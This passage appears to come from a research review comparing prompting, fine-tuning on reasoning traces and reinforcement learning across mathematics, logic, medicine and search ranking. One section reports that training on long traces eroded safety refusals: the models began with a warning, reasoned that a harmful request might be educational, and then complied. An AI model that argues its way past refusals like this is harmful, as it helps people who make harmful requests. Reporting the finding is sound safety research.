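After 20 steps, or about 5,000 examples, the model was worse than the base model on all three tests. It had learned to write very long replies but not yet to make use of the length. Replies were limited to 32,768 tokens, and even if every wrong reply had reached that limit, the correct ones would have averaged about 18,000 tokens, more than three times what the finished model needed.

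On one geometry problem, the model at step 40 derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and kept going until it ran out of tokens. At step 640, it made an arithmetic slip on the same problem, solved it again by another method, got a different result, and went back to fix the slip.

The dip lasts longest outside mathematics. By the end of the first pass, the model was well ahead on MATH-500 but still behind its starting point on IFEval. A short training run is therefore especially misleading about transfer. The dip also appeared with a constant learning rate, so the usual gradual lowering of the rate didn't cause it.

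Repetition mattered more than variety. With the number of steps and the batch size held equal, training on 2,500 examples eight times gave 61.7% on AIME, while training on 20,000 examples once gave 48.0%. But too many passes can lower scores if the learning rate is too high. When the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and made 16 passes, AIME peaked at 56.7% and then fell to 37.0%, and LiveCodeBench fell from 51.3% to 30.9%. With the normal learning rate and schedule, 16 passes did not cause such drops.

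Fine-tuning on one subject also helped with others. Long programming traces, with no mathematics questions, raised Qwen3-14B to 60.3% on AIME, not far below the 66.0% it reached with mathematics traces. Merely memorising the training examples would not produce this improvement.

This answers Huan and colleagues well, because the same set-up gives their result after one pass and the opposite result after eight. It answers Chu and colleagues less directly, because they trained without long chains of thought, and in Ren and colleagues' experiment the short solutions hardly transferred to hard mathematics. The slogan may be roughly right for short answers but wrong for long traces.

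There is also evidence that more training does not always help. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), performance on unfamiliar tasks first rose and then fell as SFT continued, the reverse of the dip and recovery. Yu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the two studies tested different tasks.

Ren and colleagues also trained the same base model with RL on the same questions for the same number of steps. It reached 86.6% on MATH-500 and 19.7% on AIME, both far below the SFT model's scores. They warn against treating this as a general ranking of the two methods, since they didn't match total computation and RL is sensitive to reward design.

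### Why the smallest model gained nothing

The same long traces had very different effects on Qwen3 base models of different sizes.

| Qwen3 base model | MATH-500 before, % | MATH-500 after, % | AIME before, % | AIME after, % | Mean MATH-500 reply after, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.9 | 56.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 16,800 |
| 4B | 70.8 | 86.2 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 7,600 |
| 8B | 76.8 | 90.1 | 12.0 | 47.7 | 6,600 |
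| 14B | 77.8 | 95.1 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 5,300 |

The 8B and 14B models score almost the same with the step-by-step prompt alone, but after identical training they are 18 points apart on AIME. A model's prompted score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will gain from fine-tuning, at least when the prompted scores are this close.

The 1.7B model produced long replies but got none of the benefit. Its replies on AIME averaged about 30,000 tokens, so most must have reached the token limit. In one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, without ever checking them, until it ran out of tokens.

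To find out what the small model had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the trained 1.7B and 14B models gave to the same training traces. The 14B model gave a higher probability to 89% of the tokens. Its largest advantages were on words such as "therefore", "alternatively", "wait" and "check", and on mathematical terms. The small model predicted tokens within a calculation fairly well but was much worse at predicting when the reasoning would change direction. The sample was only 11 traces, though these totaled about 122,000 tokens.

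Switching the small model to the short solutions or the Countdown traces also left its MATH-500 score within two points of where it began. Yu and colleagues describe remedies that others have tried for small models, such as mixing in short solutions, training on traces from smaller teacher models, or first training a medium-sized model and using it to generate the examples.

### What makes a dataset good

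"High quality" can mean that the final answers are correct, that no steps are missing, that the reasoning is well organized, or that the text suits the model being trained. Papers often use the phrase for whichever of these the study controlled. A dataset can be excellent in one respect and bad in another, and each problem needs a different remedy.

The correctness of the final answer is the easiest aspect of an example's quality to check, but it seems to matter less than expected. With small training sets, wrong final answers did little harm. Yu and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues (2026), who found that training on incorrect chains of thought even improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. They also cite Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), who found that filtering for correct final answers is not enough. Choosing examples whose steps were relevant and followed from one another improved results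 further.

The evidence for completeness is stronger. The short solutions and the NuminaMath solutions answer the same questions without long exploration, but training on the short solutions gave MATH-500 scores 7.6 points higher for Qwen3-14B and 12.2 points higher for InternLM. The SFT objective may explain the gap. When a solution skips a step, training still makes the next line more probable even though it doesn't follow from the preceding text, so the model learns to skip steps. Qwen3-14B's mean reply length on MATH-500 fell from 1,100 tokens to about 560 after the NuminaMath training.

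Missing steps may not fully explain the difference, because the two datasets also come from different writers. Qwen3-32B wrote the short solutions, which may be easy for another Qwen model to learn from. But this can't be the main reason, because InternLM comes from another developer and its performance fell even more when it was switched to NuminaMath.

Fit to the student is the hardest of the four to isolate. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argued for its importance in *Shape of Thought*. According to Yu and colleagues, the result was that chains of thought reworded by a language model could be better training data than manually constructed ones, even when the reworded chains contained errors. Du and colleagues likewise got a gain from smoothing the wording of human solutions. But a language model may also fill in gaps when it rewords a solution, so these results don't cleanly separate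 fit from completeness.

### Two teachers, both correct

The best test of structure holds correctness fixed. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected about 500,000 hard mathematics problems and had two about equally strong teacher models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, attempt every one. They kept only traces with correct answers, then fine-tuned four base models on each teacher's traces.

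| Base model (mean of five mathematics tests, %) | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |

Every student model scored higher when trained on the gpt-oss traces than on the other teacher's. The gain was about five points for the three Qwen models and 21 for Llama. On AIME 2024, Llama scored 20.1% with the other teacher's traces and 53.8% with those from gpt-oss, although both training sets covered the same questions and contained only correct answers.

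Gpt-oss was the better teacher, even though the students' training loss settled at about 0.6 on its traces, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces. A developer who chose the data with the lowest training loss would have chosen DeepSeek.

Li and colleagues explain the loss token by token. Most tokens in a trace are routine, such as the digits of a sum, and the student predicts them almost perfectly. Most of the loss comes from a few words where the reasoning turns, such as "Perhaps" or "Another" in the DeepSeek traces and "Thus" or "yields" in the gpt-oss ones. On these words the two losses were close after training, at 1.5 and 1.8. The DeepSeek traces have a lower average loss because they contain more routine tokens.

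For illustration, suppose the loss is 1.6 on each turning point and 0.05 on each routine token. If turning points are 10% of a trace, its average loss is 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.205. If they are 35%, it is 0.35 × 1.6 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.59. The student does equally well on turning points in both traces, and the first has a lower average loss only because it has fewer of them.

The researchers then had another model label every step. About 33% of DeepSeek's steps proposed a new idea, compared with 23% of gpt-oss's, while 62% of DeepSeek's steps and 75% of gpt-oss's drew a conclusion from earlier steps. DeepSeek followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. DeepSeek often drops an idea before working it out. The students learned to do the same, and some went back to ideas they had already tried without success.

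Several checks support this account:

- The researchers trained for up to three times as many steps, and the gap remained.
- They let students write up to 96,000 tokens instead of 32,000. That raised the DeepSeek-trained Qwen2.5-7B from 49.5% to 54.9%, so the limit had cost it something, but it still trailed its gpt-oss counterpart.
- They deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained. This hurt the gpt-oss students clearly and the DeepSeek students very little. In a few cases the DeepSeek students improved, which suggests that many of the lost steps had been padding.

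They also tried to improve the DeepSeek data by removing traces with a high proportion of branching words such as "Alternatively". Keeping the half with the fewest branches raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.4% to 59.6%, while keeping the other half lowered it to 56.2%. Removing the longest 20% of traces cut the score to 54.5%, so length did not appear to be the problem.

The repair recovered 2.2 points of a 5.3-point gap, so branching explains some of the difference between the teachers but probably not most of it. Counting words is a crude way to find aimless branches, and a better filter might recover more. The teachers may also differ in other ways, such as how explicitly they justify a step.

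These results need not contradict the finding that exploration is what makes long traces valuable, because Ren and colleagues compared exploration with none, while Li and colleagues compared a lot of exploration with somewhat less. Trying an idea and following it through seems to help a student, but listing ideas without following any of them does not.

The choice of teacher matters less for a strong student. When Ren and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B's traces with DeepSeek-R1's, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 95.1% to 95.3% on MATH-500 and fell from 66.0% to 59.3%, or two problems, on AIME.

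### Measuring quality before training

Most of these lessons came from training a model on a dataset and observing the results, which is expensive. In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the outcome from the data alone. They translated about 22,600 reasoning traces into Polish and had a language model rewrite them in three other styles, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged. A large model then split a sample of traces into steps and judged whether each step was valid. The researchers fine-tuned two instruction-tuned Polish models on each version and tested them on held-out problems in mathematics, programming and science.

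| Style of trace | Mean length, tokens | Judged validity, % | PLLuM-8B accuracy, % | Bielik-11B accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | n/a | n/a | 31.6 | 62.4 |
| Original detail | 2,600 | 94.3 | 37.4 | 67.1 |
| Summarized | 400 | 87.3 | 35.2 | 52.9 |
| Childlike and vague | 3,700 | 65.8 | 30.5 | 49.7 |
| Lengthened | 9,900 | 95.2 | 30.9 | 70.1 |

For the 11B model, the four versions rank in the same order by judged validity of the steps as by final accuracy. Langner and colleagues report many strong correlations like this one and conclude that such measures can replace trial and error if the developer accounts for model size.

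The evidence gives little reason to trust any particular measure. Four versions can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a useless measure will match the accuracy ranking perfectly about one time in 24. The researchers compared nine measures with six tests for two models, which makes 108 correlations. Six were perfect, and chance alone would be expected to produce four or five. This is only a rough calculation because the measures overlap.

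Lengthened traces gave the 11B model its best accuracy and the 8B model nearly its worst, while summaries considerably lowered the 11B model's accuracy. Langner and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models can use redundancy that confuses smaller ones, which fits the results across Qwen3 sizes. Their training set-up could also explain the difference between the models. They trained with a window of 8,192 tokens, but the lengthened examples averaged more than 10,000, so many may have been cut off before the end. The two models also had different learning rates and numbers of passes over the data.

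*Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selects examples for difficulty and variety instead, and tries to measure both with little computation. The method adds random noise to a copy of the model's weights, enough to double or triple its loss, and then measures the loss on the first 100 tokens of each trace. A trace usually opens by restating the problem and picking out what matters. If the noise makes that passage much harder to predict, the problem is probably hard. The method discards the easy problems, groups the rest by their loss on the first 1,000 tokens under several noisy copies, and samples across the groups for variety.

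Their selection method beat earlier ones by up to 1.7% while processing 91% fewer tokens. Better selection among decent traces seems to add a point or two of accuracy, while the choice between kinds of data, such as long traces and terse human solutions, made a difference of 20 points on MATH-500 for Qwen3-14B and 52 on AIME.

### What fine-tuning on mathematics can break

A gain in mathematics can come with losses elsewhere. Instruction following, measured by IFEval, went in both directions.

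| Training data (IFEval, %) | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 |
| Long traces | 68.9 | 56.6 | 46.9 |
| Short solutions | 71.7 | 63.7 | 52.6 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 52.8 | 37.8 | 39.1 |
| Countdown traces | 61.3 | 52.3 | 39.6 |

Training on long traces slightly improved instruction following in the Qwen models and worsened it in InternLM. It hurt IBM's Granite-4.1-8B much more, lowering its score from 55.2% to 42.3% while its AIME score rose from 36.3% to 54.7%. The short solutions, which did little for mathematics, were the best data for instruction following in all three models. They probably work as a mild form of instruction tuning, because an already tuned model wrote them and each one answers the request and stops. After this training, Qwen3-14B's mean reply length on IFEval fell from 3,700 tokens to under 600.

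The best dataset depends on what the developer wants. Short solutions are enough to train a model to answer requests neatly, and they take less compute to train on, but they are nearly useless for competition mathematics. The NuminaMath solutions worked poorly for both purposes.

Training weakened the models' refusals more. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. Qwen3-14B complied fully with 20.0% of the requests before training, 23.3% after training on the short solutions and 53.7% after training on the long traces. Compliance also rose substantially in Qwen3-8B and InternLM after training on the long traces. The short and long datasets contain the same mathematics questions and final solutions, so the chains of thought must account for most of the difference.

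According to the researchers, long traces teach a model to keep trying to get past obstacles, and it treats refusal as one of them. The trained model often began with a warning, then reasoned that the request might be educational, and complied. A keyword detector found this pattern in 67.3% of replies after training on the long traces, up from 6.3% before. During training, compliance with harmful requests rose and fell closely with the rate of this pattern.

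The detector also flagged 31.0% of replies after fine-tuning on the short solutions, about five times the original rate, although compliance had barely changed. So excuses in the reasoning can't be the whole cause, and the keyword list may also be flagging ordinary caution. The loss of refusals doesn't depend on the detector. A developer who tested Qwen3-14B only on mathematics, programming and instruction following would have seen every score go up.

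## Prompting and fine-tuning compared outside mathematics

Written steps suit mathematics unusually well because each line of a solution uses the results of earlier lines and the answer is either right or wrong. Diagnosing a patient or ranking search results may not work that way. Only a few studies have compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same models outside mathematics, and nearly all start from instruction-tuned models, so they give only indirect evidence about base models. Base models would probably perform worse before fine-tuning and gain more from it.

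### Logical deduction

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, compared the methods on logic puzzles, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their main test, FLD, has 1,100 puzzles, each with a list of facts and a hypothesis that the facts prove, disprove or leave open. The facts are nonsense, such as "This introitus is macerative and weighs", so general knowledge doesn't help. The proofs take up to 19 steps. The other tests are ProntoQA (500 puzzles of five steps each), Multi-LogiEval (390) and FOLIO (203).

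The plain prompt asked for a verdict, the step-by-step prompt added "Let's analyze this step by step," and a third prompt included a worked proof. The researchers fine-tuned on 9,500 FLD puzzles of up to 15 steps and 3,200 ProntoQA puzzles of three steps, so the test puzzles were often longer than any in training.

| Model and test (accuracy, %) | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Worked proof in prompt | SFT on proofs in English |
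|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FLD | 31.7 | 29.3 | 41.0 | 67.5 |
| Llama, ProntoQA | 64.6 | 63.8 | 48.9 | 99.6 |
| Llama, Multi-LogiEval | 40.5 | 44.6 | 59.4 | 71.3 |
| Llama, FOLIO | 54.7 | 50.7 | 46.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen, FLD | 46.6 | 50.4 | 53.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, ProntoQA | 90.6 | 90.4 | 91.1 | 97.4 |
| Qwen, Multi-LogiEval | 37.0 | 54.3 | 61.3 | 64.3 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that both kinds of prompt generally help and that worked proofs help more. That is roughly true of Qwen, but the step-by-step phrase lowered Llama's score on three of the four tests, and the worked proof lowered it on two. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models work through logic puzzles in steps even with a plain prompt, which would leave the phrase little to add.

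Qwen's reported score of 53.2% on FLD when prompted with a worked proof is doubtful. In the study's breakdown by proof length, Qwen solves about 40% of the 1,000 puzzles that can be decided from the given facts. Even a perfect score on the other 100 would bring its total to only 46%.

Fine-tuning beat all three prompts by a wide margin on FLD, the main source of the fine-tuning data. On Multi-LogiEval, a fairer test of transfer, it beat the worked proof by 12 points for Llama but only three for Qwen. On FOLIO, Llama solved five more puzzles with fine-tuning than with the plain prompt, while Qwen got its best score, 69.1%, without fine-tuning.

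Accuracy fell as proofs got longer, whatever the method:

| FLD accuracy by number of proof steps, % | 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 16–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, step-by-step prompt | 41.5 | 32.0 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama, SFT on proofs in English | 89.5 | 72.5 | 52.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama, SFT on shortened symbolic proofs | 72.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 72.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen, step-by-step prompt | 70.5 | 55.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 40.5 |
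| Qwen, SFT on proofs in English | 93.5 | 78.5 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen, SFT on shortened symbolic proofs | 68.0 | 59.5 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 45.0 |

The correct answer is "proved" for half of these puzzles and "disproved" for the other half, so a model that always answered "proved" would score 50%. The English-trained models score near 50% on the longest proofs, which is little evidence of reasoning.

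The symbolic proofs translate the facts into formal logic before deriving anything. The researchers wrote them in three styles: with every fact translated, with only the necessary facts, and with undefined symbols. Training on English proofs worked best overall. On Multi-LogiEval, Llama scored 71.3% after training on English proofs and between 50.8% and 59.7% after training on symbolic ones. Zhou and colleagues explain that pretraining text is mostly ordinary language, so a symbolic proof requires the model to translate as well as deduce. On long puzzles, however, the shortened symbolic proofs held up best for Llama, though not for Qwen.

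GPT-4.1-mini also checked every step. With a worked proof in the prompt, 4.5% of Llama's solutions contained only valid steps. After fine-tuning on English proofs, 40.9% did, so the model had learned more than how to guess better. However, the share of solutions in which every step served a later one fell from 17.4% to 8.5%. The validity check probably favors the style of the training proofs, because DeepSeek-R1 got 77% of FLD puzzles right with the same kind of prompt, but only 13.1% of its solutions passed it.

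The study did not include a model fine-tuned on verdicts alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the written proofs and how much came from practice on similar puzzles.

### Medical questions

In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 12,609 questions from 11 medical and biological tests. They also fine-tuned it on three public datasets of roughly 20,000 to 33,000 examples, each with and without reasoning traces. GPT-4o wrote the traces in medical-o1 and MedReason, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the much longer ones in m23k. A classifier sorted the test questions into those that mainly need knowledge and those that mainly need reasoning, and it agreed with expert labels 81% of the time.

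| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (accuracy, %) | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 48.4 | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 56.9 | 40.7 | 51.6 |
| SFT on medical-o1, answers only | 55.1 | 41.7 | 50.7 |
| SFT on medical-o1, with traces | 56.6 | 42.1 | 51.9 |
| SFT on MedReason, answers only | 55.1 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| SFT on MedReason, with traces | 54.9 | 41.2 | 50.4 |
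| SFT on m23k, answers only | 52.5 | 38.3 | 47.8 |
| SFT on m23k, with traces | 60.5 | 47.1 | 56.1 |

A step-by-step prompt, which needs no training, roughly matched or beat five of the six fine-tuned models. Only the model trained on long DeepSeek-R1 traces clearly beat it, by 4.5 points. With the GPT-4o datasets, training on the traces as well as the answers was barely better than training on the answers alone, and with MedReason it was slightly worse.

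After fine-tuning on the m23k answers alone, the model scored 3.8 points lower than it did with prompting. It presumably learned to answer immediately, as a mathematics model did after fine-tuning on ten bare answers.

Putting examples in the prompt worked better here than in competition mathematics. Thapa and colleagues placed the two most similar training examples before each question. With MedReason, this scored 52.8%, compared with 50.4% for fine-tuning on the same data. With m23k, it scored 51.7%, well below fine-tuning.

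The researchers then began the model's reply with a wrong guess and a promise to think again. The untuned Llama fell from 44.4% to 29.3%, and the model fine-tuned on MedReason traces fell further, from 50.4% to 24.4%. The model fine-tuned on m23k traces still scored 45.3%. When the researchers added such false starts to about a quarter of the m23k traces and retrained the model, it still scored 53.8%. A fixed opening can therefore hurt as well as help, and fine-tuning can make a model more or less vulnerable to a bad opening.

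Human reasoning can also work as training data in medicine. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) extracted diagnostic reasons from published case reports, had each model join them into reasoning traces, and then fine-tuned the model on those traces. This significantly improved diagnostic accuracy in instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. Human-written solutions did badly as training data in competition mathematics. The medical traces may have done better partly because the model being trained wrote the connecting text.

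### Ranking documents for search

A search system can use a language model to judge whether a document is relevant to a query, one document at a time. The system then ranks the documents by the probability the model gives to "true" against "false" as its verdict. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tested this with and without written reasoning before the verdict. They identify only their Llama model as instruction-tuned, but the Qwen models probably were too, since nearly all of them followed the instructions without examples.

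The table gives results on DL19, a web-search test. The measure, NDCG@10, is higher when the most relevant documents are at the top of the first ten, and a perfect order scores 100.

| Model (NDCG@10 on DL19) | Prompt, verdict only | Prompt, reasoning first | SFT, verdict only | SFT, DeepSeek-R1 traces | SFT, Gemini-3-Pro traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | failed | 44.1 | 71.4 | 60.1 | 62.5 |
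| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.2 | 66.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 69.9 | 66.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 67.4 |

With prompting alone, the smallest model could not follow the instruction to give only a verdict, so it needed to write out its reasoning to complete the task. The largest model scored nine points higher without written reasoning.

Fine-tuning helped every model, and it usually helped more when the training examples contained only verdicts, without reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that the verdict-only version led by 1 to 4 points at all model sizes, but their own scores vary more. Across seven Qwen models and three tests, the verdict-only version scored higher than the version trained on DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces in 20 of 21 comparisons, with differences ranging from 12 points in its favor to half a point against it.

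The Gemini traces were longer, and human judges preferred them in 70% of a sample of 200. Models trained on them still scored below the verdict-only version every time, and below the DeepSeek-trained models in 14 of 21 comparisons. On BRIGHT, a test of search queries that need reasoning, Qwen3-8B did better with reasoning when trained on only 10,000 examples, but the verdict-only version did better with more data.

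Chen and colleagues think the cause is that text is too coarse to express fine differences in relevance. For example, a model might directly give one document a 90% chance of being relevant and another 60%, ranking them correctly. If it first writes a paragraph about each that ends by calling the document relevant, it may then give both 99% and no longer rank one above the other. Both verdicts are still right, so accuracy doesn't suffer.

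To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B to write its verdict, then the reasoning, then the verdict again. Sorting by the first verdict scored 72.7 on DL19 and sorting by the second scored 68.2, although both verdicts had the same wording. They also used RL to reward correct verdicts. This made the reasoning models about as accurate as the verdict-only models, but the ranking gap remained.

The experiments show that reasoning weakens the ranking signal, but the explanation is less certain. The model can still attend to the query and the document when it writes its final verdict, so it could in principle recover the finer judgement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reading the score differently might narrow the gap.

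*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports a similar problem in detectors for unsafe text and hallucinations. Reasoning raised the detectors' overall accuracy but made them worse at catching such text under a strict limit on false alarms. Performance under that limit also depends on the exact order of the scores.

### Which tasks reward written steps

In the widest comparison, *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large Qwen3 model answer 1.3 million general questions twice, with its reasoning mode on and off. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other, which isolates what the reasoning traces add to fine-tuning. The base models that were not fine-tuned took the tests with three worked examples in the prompt, so the study does not measure step-by-step prompting.

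Training on reasoning traces helped most in mathematics and on questions with free-form answers, including reading comprehension. There, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on traces came close to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on short answers. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and common sense, the gains were small or inconsistent, and the smallest models did as well when trained on short answers. Reasoning also increased the computation per answer 10 to 15 times on multiple-choice questions, compared with about seven times on free-form ones.

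*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard et al., 2025), the revised version of the study, reached a different practical conclusion by comparing models at equal compute. Using a larger model with short answers was usually better, and reasoning traces were worthwhile only on free-form tasks with models of at least 7 billion parameters. Even then, using traces for a quarter to a half of the training data gave most of the benefit.

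Written steps help when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model cannot work out at once, as in a twelve-step proof. They tend to help less when the model must recall a fact, and they can hurt when it must make a fine judgement of degree. The medical results complicate this pattern, because the step-by-step prompt added 8.5 points on knowledge questions but only 4.7 on reasoning questions. Writing down what it knows about a disease may help a model recall the relevant fact. The comparison is rough, though, because the classifier makes errors.

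When reasoning steps don't help with a task, step-by-step prompting and fine-tuning on traces gain little from them. Fine-tuning can still help by training the model on the answers, as it did for the smallest ranking model. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry questions could improve a model's answers while causing it to stop writing valid reasoning traces. Methods designed to protect the traces preserved them and also improved chemistry scores.

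A developer can check whether step-by-step reasoning helps by comparing a model's answers with and without it, but the check can mislead when the model is weak. On BRIGHT, prompting Qwen2.5-7B to reason first raised its score from 11.1 to 15.3. After fine-tuning, it scored 21.7 without reasoning and 21.0 with it.

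## Prompting or fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Developers often use RL after prompting or SFT. RL needs correct answers to reward, and a base model that drifts into writing new questions may not produce any. Developers can fix this with a training template that gets the model to answer, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, or by first fine-tuning the model on worked solutions.

### Why RL needs both right and wrong answers

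Many recent experiments use an RL method called GRPO, which compares a model's answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a program gives each one a reward *r*. The advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question.

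If the model succeeds on a question with probability *p*, a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − *p*<sup>8</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>. That is 83% when *p* is 20%, but only 4% when *p* is 0.5%. The grading program can reward only answers it can parse, so *p* depends on whether the model formats its answer correctly as well as whether it solves the problem. A model that reaches the right answer 20% of the time but puts only one answer in 40 in a form the program can parse has a *p* of 0.5%.

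RL can still start from a low success rate. In a batch of 1,024 questions with eight answers each, a success rate of 0.5% gives about 41 right answers. As training makes right answers more common, more questions become useful for training. If the model never succeeds, this process cannot begin.

A model's solutions can also vary too little. Of the two hypothetical models with a pass@1 of 21%, the one that always solves the same problems never produces a mixed group, while the one with an equal chance on every problem produces a mixed group on about 85% of them. SFT can push a model toward the first case if it makes the model write nearly the same solution every time. A higher score before RL therefore does not guarantee a higher score after it.

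### Prompts and rewards for weaker base models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied RL, with no SFT beforehand, to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 8,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH.

The prompt varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models follow instructions poorly, so their prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:" and "Let's think step by step." The other models got Alibaba's chat template with a request to box the answer. In preliminary runs with the chat template prompt, the weaker models wrote a lot of irrelevant or nonsensical text early on, which made training unstable. The simple prompt probably suits them because they only have to continue the phrase.

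A strict format rule did more harm than good. Zeng and colleagues compared their usual correctness-only reward with one that gave −1 to any reply without the required format. Under the stricter rule, a correct solution with its answer in plain text earns less than a wrong answer in a box, so RL can push the model away from good reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's replies quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, yet later in training it lost accuracy and its chains of thought got much shorter. The penalty's direct effect does not explain this well, because Qwen2.5-7B had little formatting to correct. The researchers argue that rigid rules discourage exploration.

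The difficulty of the training questions also affected the results. On the hard set, Mistral-7B rarely earned a reward, and its replies grew longer without improving. Qwen2.5-7B did worst on the easiest set. Both results fit the GRPO formula, under which a model learns nothing from questions it always or never solves. A developer whose model earns no rewards can therefore try easier questions before resorting to SFT.

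### Short solutions lower the ceiling

To test whether SFT makes a better starting point, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They began RL from the base model and from versions with 100 and 500 steps of SFT. The fine-tuned versions started with much higher accuracy, but the base model eventually surpassed them. The version with 500 steps of SFT had the lowest peak accuracy.

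The models also reasoned differently. When the base model went straight into RL, checking and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% of its replies on a set of olympiad problems. These behaviours peaked at a lower level when RL followed 100 steps of SFT, and when it followed 500 steps, checking and listing cases declined in the later part of RL.

The solutions that Zeng and colleagues describe as high-quality come from NuminaMath, the dataset whose solutions lowered the scores of both base models in Ren and colleagues' experiments. They may well be correct, but they are short and contain little of the exploration that RL would otherwise reinforce. The result is therefore better evidence against SFT on short solutions than against SFT in general, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that long chains of thought might work better.

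They also repeated the test with OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction-tuning dataset, and gave every version the same RL training.

| SFT steps before RL (accuracy after RL, %) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Mean of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6 | 16.7 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 69.4 | 10.4 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 65.2 | 6.7 | 44.6 |
| 200 | 59.0 | 2.1 | 38.9 |
| 1,000 | 48.8 | 2.5 | 34.4 |
| 4,000 | 52.0 | 2.1 | 34.0 |

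Each step used 512 examples, so about 10,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning lowered scores by five points on average. GSM8K accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.7% over the whole range, so most of the loss was on harder problems. Zeng and colleagues conclude that RL works best on a base model with no SFT at all. That goes further than their evidence, since neither dataset contained long reasoning traces. The scores in the table are also the best from the first 100 rounds of RL, so some fine-tuned versions may have improved more slowly but could have caught up with more training.

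### Problems the model almost never solves

SFT before RL is most useful when the model produces almost no correct answers to reinforce. Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to do medical calculations from patient notes. They trained one version with RL alone and another with SFT on about 2,000 examples with written reasoning, followed by RL.

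| Type of question (accuracy, %) | Before training | RL only | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 9.7 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 52.0 |
| Physical measurements | 15.8 | 86.3 | 49.2 | 81.3 |
| Dates | 1.7 | 35.0 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| Dosage conversion | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Severity scores | 8.8 | 7.5 | 16.3 | 18.8 |

RL alone did not improve accuracy on dosage conversion. A typical question is which intravenous dose of prednisolone matches an oral dose of cortisone. A model that does not know the conversion cannot work it out by reasoning, and the untrained model gave at least one correct answer in 12 attempts on only 3.4% of the training questions. SFT alone raised accuracy to 75%, so the model evidently learned the missing facts from the examples, and RL after SFT added five percentage points. On physical measurements, RL alone did better than SFT followed by RL.

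Lin and colleagues propose using pass@12 on the training questions to decide whether to begin with SFT. Across the seven types of question, it explained 91% of the variation in how much RL alone helped. Seven data points are few, but the test takes little compute and directly measures whether the model produces correct answers for RL to reward.

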